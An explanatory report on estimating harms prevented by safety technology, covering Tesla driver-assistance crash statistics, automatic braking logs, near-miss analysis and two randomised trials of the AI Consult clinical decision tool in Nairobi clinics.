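An insurance price reflects the insurer's forecast of claims, its expenses, its profit and its wish to attract customers, so two companies can price the use of the same software very differently. Tesla's own insurance gives a discount of up to 10% a month to drivers who use the software for more than half their miles, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*. If Lemonade charged entirely by the mile, a driver who used the software for 60% of her miles would save 30%. The two discounts can't both be direct measures of how many crashes the software prevents, and neither has to be. Lemonade may be willing to sell a new product cheaply to win Tesla owners, and Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026) reports that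 it already expects to reduce the rate further as Tesla updates the software.

Even perfectly accurate per-mile insurance prices would not measure the software's effect on crashes, because drivers choose when to turn it on. If they use it on easy roads and take over in heavy traffic or snow, the miles it drives would be cheap to insure whoever was driving. Lemonade could correctly charge half as much for those miles even if the software prevented no crashes. To measure the software's effect, an analyst would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads in similar weather, with and without it.

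Insurers also care about the cost of claims, which can move differently from the number of crashes. Mazda's package A went with 3% fewer collision claims, but the average claim cost 4% more, so insurers' total collision losses barely changed. The average rose partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because the system mostly prevents cheap, low-speed crashes, leaving the more expensive ones. An insurer that priced collision coverage strictly by its costs would therefore give no discount for the package, even though it prevents collisions.

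The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, argues that insurers still need credible data on how often automated cars have claims, what caused them and what repairs cost before they price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Lemonade is now collecting some of that data. If it published its claims per million miles with the software on and off, broken down by road type and software version, outsiders could estimate how many crashes the software prevents and judge whether its half-price rate was too generous.

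## Device logs and reconstructed near misses

Lemonade can charge a separate rate for the miles that software drives because each Tesla records when the software is on. Unlike owners' reports and crash records, such telemetry includes every intervention, even half a second of braking that the driver didn't notice or credited to another feature, and the exposure over which the interventions occurred, such as miles driven.

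The counts can be very large. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data prepared for the company's application to European regulators, covers North America from January to October 2025. In that period, people manually drove Teslas with automatic emergency braking 25 billion miles, and the system activated 4.67 million times. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have about two activations a year.

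### Why an intervention is not a prevented harm

Nobody can observe whether a harm would have followed without an intervention, so an analyst has to give each intervention a probability and add the probabilities up:

prevented harms = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here n is the number of interventions, and each p is the probability that harm would have followed if the system had not acted on that occasion. If 1,000 automatic braking events have an average probability of 3%, they prevented about 30 crashes.

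Judging each event yes or no can produce badly wrong totals. Suppose each of the 1,000 events had a 3% chance of ending in a crash without the system. A reviewer who counts only events where a crash was more likely than not will report no prevented crashes, while a company that counts every activation will report 1,000. The same problem affects alert logs in clinics and counts of blocked cyberattacks.

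The analyst must then subtract the harms the interventions caused. If 400 of the 1,000 events were needless, and one needless stop in 200 led to a rear-end crash, the system caused two crashes and the net benefit is 28. The log may miss some of these crashes, because a car that brakes needlessly doesn't record a collision between two vehicles behind it.

Crash counts put an upper limit on the average probability that an automatic braking event prevented a crash. Over the same 25 billion miles, the hand-driven Teslas had about 12,700 crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint fired, and about 38,600 milder ones. At 3% per event, automatic braking would have prevented 140,000 crashes, nearly three times as many as the cars had. Even if it had prevented half of the crashes they would otherwise have had, that would be 51,000, or 1.1% of the events. PARTS found a reduction of about half only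 for front-to-rear crashes, which are under a third of all recorded crashes, so the true average is probably well below 1%. These figures exclude any prevented impacts that would have changed the car's speed by less than 8 km/h, because Tesla doesn't record them.

The formula also counts almost one full prevented crash when the system intervenes for a driver who was looking at her phone because she trusted the car, even though the system created that risk. Analysts can't detect this from a log of interventions, so they still need to compare crash rates with and without the system.

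### Raters who watch the video

One way to estimate the probabilities is to have trained people watch video of what happened. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) is the largest published example for trucks. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried it out for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The researchers fitted their own recorders to 150 trucks from seven companies. For up to a year, the recorders filmed the road and the driver's face and logged every warning and automatic braking event.

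The trucks covered about 3.2 million miles and produced 885,000 activations, nearly all of them lane departure warnings or alerts about following too closely. Automatic braking came on only 264 times. Raters watched video of 6,000 activations, including every braking event. When several activations came within five seconds of each other, the researchers kept only the most urgent one to avoid counting the same incident more than once.

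The raters sorted each braking event into one of three categories. Some came before a conflict, meaning a situation that required someone to act to avoid a crash. In others, the radar was tracking a real vehicle but no conflict followed. The rest were false, because the radar was tracking something irrelevant, such as an object in another lane. The report gives separate results for the two manufacturers, which it calls Company A and Company B.

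| Automatic braking events | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 234 | 30 |
| Before a real conflict | 31% | 60% |
| Real vehicle, no conflict | 68% | 13% |
| False | 0.4% | 27% |

Company B's 27% represents only eight events, and its true share of false activations could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The false events were brief, averaging 0.1 seconds for Company A and 0.3 seconds for Company B, and they slowed the trucks very little, so they probably caused little harm. Warnings about stationary objects were false far more often, about 97% of the time, and many were reactions to overhead objects.

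About 91 of the 264 braking events came before a real conflict, but the system did not necessarily prevent a crash in each one. In most conflicts across all types of activation, the driver had enough time to avoid a crash without a rapid manoeuvre. The driver was already looking at the road ahead in 97% of the braking events before a conflict, and Grove and colleagues found that drivers often braked before the system did.

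If one in ten of the 91 events would have ended in a crash, the system prevented about nine crashes, or 2.8 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles. Trucks on freight routes differ from cars in cities, but 2.8 prevented crashes of a single kind still looks too high. The average probability of a crash was therefore probably below 10%, even for the events that the raters judged serious.

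The study couldn't settle this by counting crashes, because the trucks had no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems target. Zero crashes in 3.2 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per million miles.

Raters can also disagree about what makes braking necessary. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, find three meanings in the literature. Braking may be necessary because the driver would expect it, because the situation was dangerous by some measure, or because a collision would otherwise have happened. Grove and colleagues' raters used a version of the second meaning, but the formula for prevented harms requires the third. Betschinske and Peters also warn that raters often don't know what the system was reacting to. If a car brakes for an object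 that doesn't exist while a real hazard is nearby, a rater may record a correct intervention.

Researchers could improve on categories by asking raters for the probability of a crash. They could then check the raters' accuracy with video from cars that have no automatic braking, stopping each clip at the moment a system would have acted. Since the researchers know how each event ended, they could see whether crashes followed in about 5% of the clips that raters gave a 5% chance.

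### Replaying the event without the system

Engineers can also use the recorded positions and speeds to calculate what would have happened without the system's braking. The physics is simple, but they have to assume what the driver would have done.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary car 40 metres ahead when its automatic brakes come on. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. The car would cover the remaining 15 metres in 0.75 seconds, so a driver who braked equally hard within that time would have stopped without help. If a replay without automatic braking assumes that the driver never brakes, the probability of a crash is 100%. If it uses a model in which 80% of attentive drivers brake in time, the probability is 20%.

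Truck drivers in the NHTSA study took about half a second on average to brake after automatic braking began. But the same system had already warned nearly all of them before a real conflict, and they might have reacted more slowly without it. A replay with the system off therefore can't simply assume the same reaction times.

Betschinske and Peters assume that the driver does not react to the danger. They ran a simple simulated braking system on drone recordings of real traffic, in which cars covered about 58,600 km. The system would have braked 358 times. They set aside 108 of these cases because a vehicle's recording ended before the predicted collision. In the rest, they moved the car along its recorded path with its acceleration held constant, while other road users moved as they had in the recording. If the car and the other road user then collided, the prediction behind the braking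 was correct.

This is a reasonable way to check whether a braking system predicts collisions correctly, because such systems exist mainly for inattentive drivers. It would be a poor way to count prevented crashes, because the people in the recordings had no help from the simulated system, and a driver who saw the hazard and braked in time would still count as saved by it.

Other simulations leave the driver out altogether. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) reports one such simulation, of systems that protect cyclists and pedestrians, and notes that Bärgman, Boda and Dozza found in 2017 that the driver model has a large effect on the estimated benefit. In *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which automatic braking was 64% effective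 if the driver did not brake, 72% if she braked lightly and 85% if she braked as hard as possible.

Tan and colleagues also compare simulations with crash records. In simulations, automatic braking prevents 40% to 72% of the crashes it targets, compared with 27% to 46% in the crash records they review. They attribute the gap to the ideal conditions in simulations, which leave out how often people use the feature and how they drive. PARTS's later figure of 49% for front-to-rear crashes is slightly above their range for crash records, perhaps because the systems have improved, but still in the lower half of the simulated range.

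Waymo has used replays to remove the human instead of the system. When a trained operator took over from the software during testing, its engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. Such a replay estimates the harms that the human prevented, which count against the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cautions that a simulation can predict only what could have occurred. Other drivers might have reacted differently, so some simulated collisions would not have happened, and some simulated near misses might have been collisions. It suggests assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes for each event, which the formula for prevented harms requires.

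### Near crashes as stand-ins for crashes

Field tests rarely last long enough to include many crashes. According to Tan and colleagues, a typical test has 20 to 200 vehicles or drivers and generally no crashes, so researchers compare near crashes instead. If there were always ten near crashes for every crash, a system that halved near crashes would also halve crashes, and researchers would not need to estimate a crash probability for each event.

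The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which Virginia Tech ran in the early 2000s, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes, or about eleven near crashes for every crash. Feng Guo and colleagues analysed these data in 2010 and found that crashes and near crashes tended to rise and fall together, with no sign that they had different causes. Including near crashes made some behaviours look less dangerous than they were, but it made the estimates much more precise.

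Tesla's logs are evidence against a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. The company treats a lower rate of automatic braking as a sign of safer driving, because each event means a crash was close. The table shows how far automatic braking events per mile fall, and how far crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint fall, when cars using Full Self-Driving are compared with cars driven by hand.

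| Type of road | Fewer braking events with the software | Fewer airbag crashes with the software | Braking events per airbag crash, by hand | Braking events per airbag crash, with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73% | 45% | 557 | 263 |
| Arterial road | 80% | 69% | 383 | 239 |
| Urban collector road | 81% | 50% | 304 | 115 |
| Local road | 84% | 40% | 344 | 94 |

On every type of road, braking events fell much more than crashes did. Local roads had the largest fall in braking events and the smallest fall in crashes. An analyst who had only the braking data and assumed a fixed ratio of braking events to crashes would have predicted 84% fewer airbag crashes on local roads, twice the reduction that Tesla recorded. A likely reason is that the software keeps a longer following distance and brakes earlier, which prevents many mild conflicts but does less to prevent crashes that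 automatic braking wouldn't have stopped.

A company that sells a braking system can present a rise in activations as more crashes prevented, while Tesla presents a drop as fewer dangerous situations. Either reading could be right in a particular case, so the number of activations alone doesn't show whether drivers have become safer.

Studies also define near misses differently. Tan and colleagues describe a test of blind spot detection on trucks that found 33 relevant safety-critical events in about 1.16 million km, and a test of lane and blind spot warnings on cars that found 1,946 near crashes in about 343,000 km. The rate in the car test was about 200 times higher, and much of that difference must come from what each study counted. Sun, Bi and colleagues (2021), in *Driving Risk Assessment Using Near-Miss Events*, count exceeding 100 km/h as a near miss, as well as braking at high speed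 and harsh acceleration or deceleration. They used these events to score the risk of 182 vehicles in China over six days. A higher rate of fuel use was associated with more high-speed braking but less harsh deceleration, so a vehicle's score could depend on which event the insurer chose. The data included no crashes that could show which choice was better.

A more careful statistical method uses how close each near crash came. Suppose a year of logs contains 640 encounters in which two vehicles came within 1 second of colliding, 160 within 0.75 seconds, 40 within 0.5 seconds and 10 within 0.25 seconds. The number falls by a factor of four with each quarter second, so extending this pattern to zero seconds gives an estimate of 2.5 collisions. This is a simple case of extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from smaller floods.

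The prediction is only as reliable as the pattern it is based on. With 10 encounters in the closest group, the true average could be anywhere from about 5 to 18. Drivers who fall asleep are a more serious problem, because they don't brake at all, while drivers in near crashes brake slightly too late. If many collisions happen this way, a prediction based on near crashes by alert drivers will be too low. Automatic braking also changes the closest encounters, since it acts only when a collision is very near. To estimate what would have happened without the system, an analyst has to extrapolate from encounters that ended before it would have acted.

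### What crash recorders leave out

Many cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves data from the last few seconds before a crash. In some Hondas from model year 2016 onwards, it also saves whether the safety systems were on and whether they activated. In *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt examined 150 of these Hondas from a federal sample of crashes between 2017 and 2021 in which at least one vehicle needed towing.

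Automatic braking was on in 149 of the 150 cars. It gave a warning before six of the crashes and braked in three. These counts don't show that the system rarely works, because the sample leaves out every crash it prevented. If the brakes had prevented 97 crashes and failed to prevent three, the researchers would have found the same three cars. The researchers also did not select by crash type, so many of the 150 crashes may have been of kinds that automatic braking doesn't address. Wiacek and colleagues state that their study does not measure effectiveness.

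The recorders do show which systems were on at the time of the crash, unlike the HLDI and PARTS data. Lane departure warning and lane keeping were off in 77 of the 150 Hondas, which probably partly explains why lane systems showed so little benefit in PARTS's crash records. Automatic braking was almost always on, so the effect of having it installed should be nearly the same as the effect of having it on, at least in Hondas.

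### Tesla's crash statistics

Even a complete list of crashes is of little use for judging safety without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and a comparison. Tesla has data on both crashes and miles for its own cars, but in its best-known claims it compares their crash rate with a figure for all American vehicles.

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car on Full Self-Driving was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but had compared them with all American crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a statistician at the University of Michigan, used federal data to compare only airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

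Benedetti did not conclude that the software is three times safer, because other differences remained. The average Tesla in the United States is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have safety features that older ones lack. Drivers also use the software mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Ten of the 11 safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing. In November 2025 Tesla removed its older Autopilot system from the calculation and reduced its claim to about seven times, but kept the comparison with towed vehicles.

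Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, and it did not respond when Claims Journal carried another Reuters report in June on the senators' letter. In its published method, Tesla considers three federal databases and argues that towed-vehicle crashes are closest in severity to its own airbag crashes, because about 72% of the crashes in the broader police database involve only property damage and the third database covers only deaths. That is a good reason to prefer towed-vehicle crashes to all police-reported crashes, but it doesn't explain why Tesla did not use the airbag crashes in the towed-vehicle database.

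The federal data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company estimated the split from its own manually driven cars. Its "U.S. average" for highways therefore depends partly on Tesla's own data. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the average, and says the most direct comparison is between its own cars with and without the software.

This is a better comparison, and the *Article 39* data allow a rough check. Cars using the software had 382 airbag crashes in 1.9 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles, while hand-driven cars with automatic braking had 0.51 per million. But 63% of the software's miles were on highways, against 46% for hand-driven cars. At the hand-driven crash rate for each type of road, the software's miles would have produced about 752 crashes, so the actual total was 49% lower.

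| Comparison | Miles between crashes, relative to the comparator |
|---|---|
| Teslas on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (airbag crashes) against all US vehicles (towed) | 10 times |
| Teslas on Full Self-Driving (airbag) against all US vehicles (towed) | 7 times |
| Teslas on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (airbag) against all US vehicles (airbag) | about 3 times |
| Teslas on Full Self-Driving against hand-driven Teslas with automatic braking, all roads together | 2.5 times |
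| The same, matched by type of road | 2 times |

The last figure still doesn't isolate the crashes that the software prevented. Tesla says that it can't adjust these data for traffic, weather, time of day or route difficulty, and that readers should not treat the results as causal. It limits the software's miles to cars with Hardware 4, a recent onboard computer, but describes no such limit for the hand-driven miles. The comparison also credits the software with every crash that the supervising driver prevented by taking over. The difference of 370 crashes therefore combines the effects of the software, the car, the driver and the driver's choice of when to use the software.

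Tesla has nevertheless used its favourable ratio to claim that Full Self-Driving could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. Some researchers told Reuters that these figures are meaningless because they assume that every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla that runs the software and is seven times safer.

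The estimated reduction in crashes also depends on the rule for assigning a crash to the software. Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* quotes Tesla's explanation that five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. A longer window would also include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software. But if, for example, 40 more crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after the driver switched it off, the total would rise from 382 to 422 and the reduction would shrink from 49% to 44%. Tesla could publish the results for both windows.

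### The missing miles behind the 2017 Autosteer figure

An earlier Tesla statistic shows how badly gaps in mileage data can distort a crash rate. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Its report used Tesla's data to compare crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, and Tesla and many news reports cited the figure as evidence that Autopilot prevented crashes.

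Quality Control Systems, a small American research firm, sued for the data and published its analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. For more than half of the roughly 43,800 cars, Tesla had not supplied the exact mileage at which the car received Autosteer. NHTSA left out the miles it could not place before or after that point, and these were concentrated among cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer.

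Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes in 20 million miles before Autosteer and 30 crashes in 30 million miles after it. The rate is 1.0 crash per million miles in both periods. If the data omit 5 million of the earlier miles but include all the crashes, the earlier rate becomes 20 ÷ 15, or 1.33. Autosteer then appears to have cut the crash rate by 25%, although the true rate did not change.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage data, and among them the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. The 40% fall that NHTSA reported therefore depended on how it treated the missing mileage. The 59% rise doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because these cars were a small and possibly unusual part of the fleet and had few crashes. NHTSA also compared cars with and without Autosteer installed, whether or not the driver was using it. In 2018 it called the comparison cursory and said that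 it had not assessed how effective the technology was.

### Who holds the logs

Quality Control Systems found the error only because it obtained the data for individual cars. Outsiders usually can't get such data because manufacturers hold nearly all the telemetry, and Reuters reports that Tesla keeps the crash data behind its current statistics secret. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla also holds videos of drivers taking over at the last second after the software failed to recognise pedestrians, and that only some staff had permission to see them. Reuters did not see the videos. If they exist, they record harms that drivers prevented, and an outside estimate of the software's net benefit would need them.

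Federal reports fill only part of the gap. Two senators pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that it doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how such redactions limit what the public can learn from recent filings. NHTSA said in June that it was reviewing the letter.

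The senators also say that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla may receive nothing. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes, and no audit of Tesla's own database would reveal it. If it happens equally often with the software on and off, it has little effect on comparisons within Tesla's fleet. But it makes Tesla look better in comparisons with national figures, because police still record severe crashes involving other makes.

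The studies in this section suggest some workable ways to get access to device logs. Anyone with a Honda and a commercial reading tool can retrieve the car's crash record. Grove and colleagues installed their own cameras, with the drivers' consent, to avoid relying on manufacturers, but they captured only 264 braking events. Sun and colleagues could use only 182 vehicles because their data provider treated the rest as commercially private. Tesla says that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, spent several months working with it to check how the *Article 39* data assign crashes to the software, whether the data contain duplicates and whether they match the cars' telemetry. That is a serious check, but outsiders still can't repeat the analysis.

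To estimate prevented harms, independent researchers would need the miles driven with the system on and off, broken down by road, weather, time of day and software version. They would need every crash classified under more than one attribution rule, and a way to find crashes that the telemetry missed, such as matching vehicle identification numbers to police reports. They would also need video of interventions they had picked at random themselves, with faces and number plates blurred. A sample of 2,000 of the 4.67 million braking events would be enough to distinguish an average crash probability of 1%, or about 47,000 prevented crashes, from one of 0.1%, or about 4,700.

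## Trials and staggered introductions in medicine

Researchers studying a car's safety system have to estimate what would have happened if the system had not acted, even when they have the car's video and logs. In medicine, they can often observe this in a comparison group. Cars leave the factory with their safety features, but a hospital or chain of clinics decides which clinicians get a new tool and when. If it assigns the tool at random or introduces it in stages, the patients treated without the tool show roughly what would have happened to the other patients without it.

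### Building the comparison

A randomised trial decides at random who gets the tool. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so any difference in outcomes that is too large to be chance must be due to the tool. This assumes that researchers count outcomes the same way in both groups, and that giving the tool to one group does not affect the other. Trials of medical software usually assign clinicians or whole clinics, because what a doctor learns from using the software with one patient also affects how she treats the next. This makes the results less precise. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so 9,000 patients of 100 clinicians give less information than 9,000 patients assigned individually.

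In a staggered rollout, clinics receive the tool on different dates until all of them have it, and analysts compare those that have it with those still waiting. They assume that the order is unrelated to how the clinics would have changed without the tool, which is safest if managers draw the order by lot. Clinics that already have the tool make a poor comparison group for those just receiving it. Suppose errors in the early clinics fall by 1 per 1,000 visits in the first quarter and by another 1 in the second, as clinicians learn to use the tool. The late clinics get it in the second quarter, and their errors also fall by 1. An analyst who compared the two groups' changes in that quarter would conclude that the tool did nothing, although it helped both.

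Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. Here is an invented example, in errors per 1,000 visits:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the tool | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Clinics without it | 8 | 7 | −1 |

effect of the tool = (6 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −1

The clinics with the tool improved by 2 per 1,000, but the others improved by 1 without it, perhaps because of new guidelines or a mild flu season. The tool therefore accounts for 1 per 1,000 if the two trends would otherwise have matched. Nobody can observe the trend the first group would have had without the tool, though analysts can check whether the groups moved together in earlier months. The assumption fails if managers give the tool first to clinics that have just had an unusually bad quarter. Errors there would probably have fallen anyway, and analysts would wrongly attribute that fall to the tool.

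The method also needs many visits when errors are this rare. To detect a difference of 1 per 1,000 reliably, researchers would need about 230,000 visits in each of the four cells of the table, and more if errors cluster by clinician.

Some tools raise an alert when a risk score passes a fixed threshold, so researchers can compare patients just below and just above it. This is called a regression discontinuity design. If the threshold is a predicted risk of 8%, patients at 7.9% and 8.1% are nearly identical, but only the second group's doctors get an alert. If 7 in 100 patients die just below the threshold and 6 in 100 just above it, the alert prevents about one death per 100 patients near the threshold. The analyst assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that staff can't nudge scores across it. The result is weak evidence about patients at much higher risk, who may benefit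 more from the alert, or less if their doctors are already worried.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, works inside the clinics' electronic records. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can open, or red for a pop-up she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her plan or keep it.

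*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the introduction of AI Consult. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covers nearly 40,000 visits, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool and Penda adjusted it. Penda called this a quality improvement project, but random assignment made it a randomised trial in most respects.

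For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", logging every alert but displaying none. Tesla's automatic braking logs, by contrast, don't show when the system would have acted in cars that lacked it.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them about the tool or the study. The physicians scored each visit from 1 to 5 in four areas, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

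| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, these reductions would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits and treatment errors in about 29,000. But an error by this standard is very different from an injury. The raters found errors in more than half the treatment plans, and most of those patients recovered.

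The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. As with drivers' reports, rating mistakes that are equally common in both groups shrink the measured difference, so the true difference may be larger. But the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. A visit can be rated better because its note is fuller, even if the care was no better. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where the score depends most directly on what the clinician writes down.

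OpenAI's own models did the same rating task, and their ratings showed larger benefits than the physicians' did, including 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a similar model had been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

### Alerts, opinions and patients

Shadow mode let Penda compare the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert in the two groups. At first it was 35% to 40% in both, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often missing or ignoring them. Penda then enlisted respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians and showed each one how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

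Unresolved alerts corresponded to worse care in most areas. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For tests, error rates did not differ by colour. A clinician can also clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes, and Penda was encouraging clinicians to clear them. The fall from 40% to 20% therefore shows that clinicians responded to the alerts, but only the physicians' ratings show that care improved.

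In an anonymous survey, all 36 clinicians with the tool who responded said it had improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Another 21 did not respond. Clinicians could all approve of the tool whether its effect was large or small. Some respondents also had complaints, including one who wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead".

The survey did not cover how much time the tool added. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes of attention on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. At roughly 3.4 extra minutes per visit and one treatment error averted in every 14 visits, they spent about 47 extra minutes for each error averted. In a busy clinic that extra time lengthens the queue, and the figures would not include a patient who gives up and goes home.

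Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The 0.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, with a plausible range from about 1.1 points fewer to 0.1 more. Even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the seven-point fall in treatment errors, and would mean that about one in 14 averted treatment errors changed whether a patient felt better eight days later.

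Patients' answers are a weak check on care. Those who received inappropriate medicines, according to the physician raters, were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one were presumably satisfied, whether or not they needed it.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five about patients of clinicians without AI Consult and seven about patients of clinicians with it. This difference is not evidence that AI Consult made care more or less safe, because if it had no effect, 12 reports would still split at least this unevenly about three times in four. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, also warns that patient numbers and reporting culture distort such counts, so a rise may mean only that staff are reporting more.

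The content of the reports is more informative than their number. In three of the five cases without the tool, hidden red alerts had pointed to a problem that the clinician missed. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. In three of the seven cases with the tool, the software gave advice that might have averted or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One of these patients, an infant with fever and low oxygen, also died, early in the study when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In three more cases with the tool, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. The notes for the remaining three reports, two without the tool and one with it, lacked the information needed to judge. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice caused harm.

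These reviews can suggest that a harm was preventable, but they can't count the harms that were prevented, because those generate no safety reports. They are also open to hindsight bias. At least one red alert appeared early in 45% to 50% of visits without the tool, so a reviewer looking back after a bad outcome would often find one even if alerts had nothing to do with harm. The alerts in these cases concerned the right problem, which makes coincidence less likely. But clinicians who could see red alerts did not always act on them, so the chance that a visible alert would have saved the patient with chest pain was well below 100%.

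| Evidence | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors, rated by physicians | 49% of visits | 57% of visits |
| Visits ending with an unresolved red alert, late in the study | 20% | 40% |
| Clinicians who said the tool improved their care | 36 of 36 who answered | did not have it |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Patient safety reports | 7 | 5 |

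The ratings, alert logs and clinicians' opinions all indicate that AI Consult improved what clinicians did, but the two measures closest to harm are too imprecise to show whether patients were better off.

### A second trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI supplied computing credits but had no part in the design or analysis. Neither the patients nor the researchers who telephoned them on days 3 and 14 knew which group a patient was in. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know, decided which cases counted as treatment failures, such as a return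 visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral, a missed diagnosis or a death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant.

The raw figures slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours AI Consult. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. An invented example shows the effect:

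| | Treatment failures with the tool | Treatment failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool reduces failures in each clinic, but the totals are equal because most of its users saw sicker patients. Adjusting for the clinic is therefore sensible, but the estimate then depends on a statistical model as well as on random assignment. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could not tell from this description that eight more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it.

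The trial did confirm the improvement in clinicians' work. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Better notes and plans may eventually make patients healthier, but over 14 days the trial ruled out only a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

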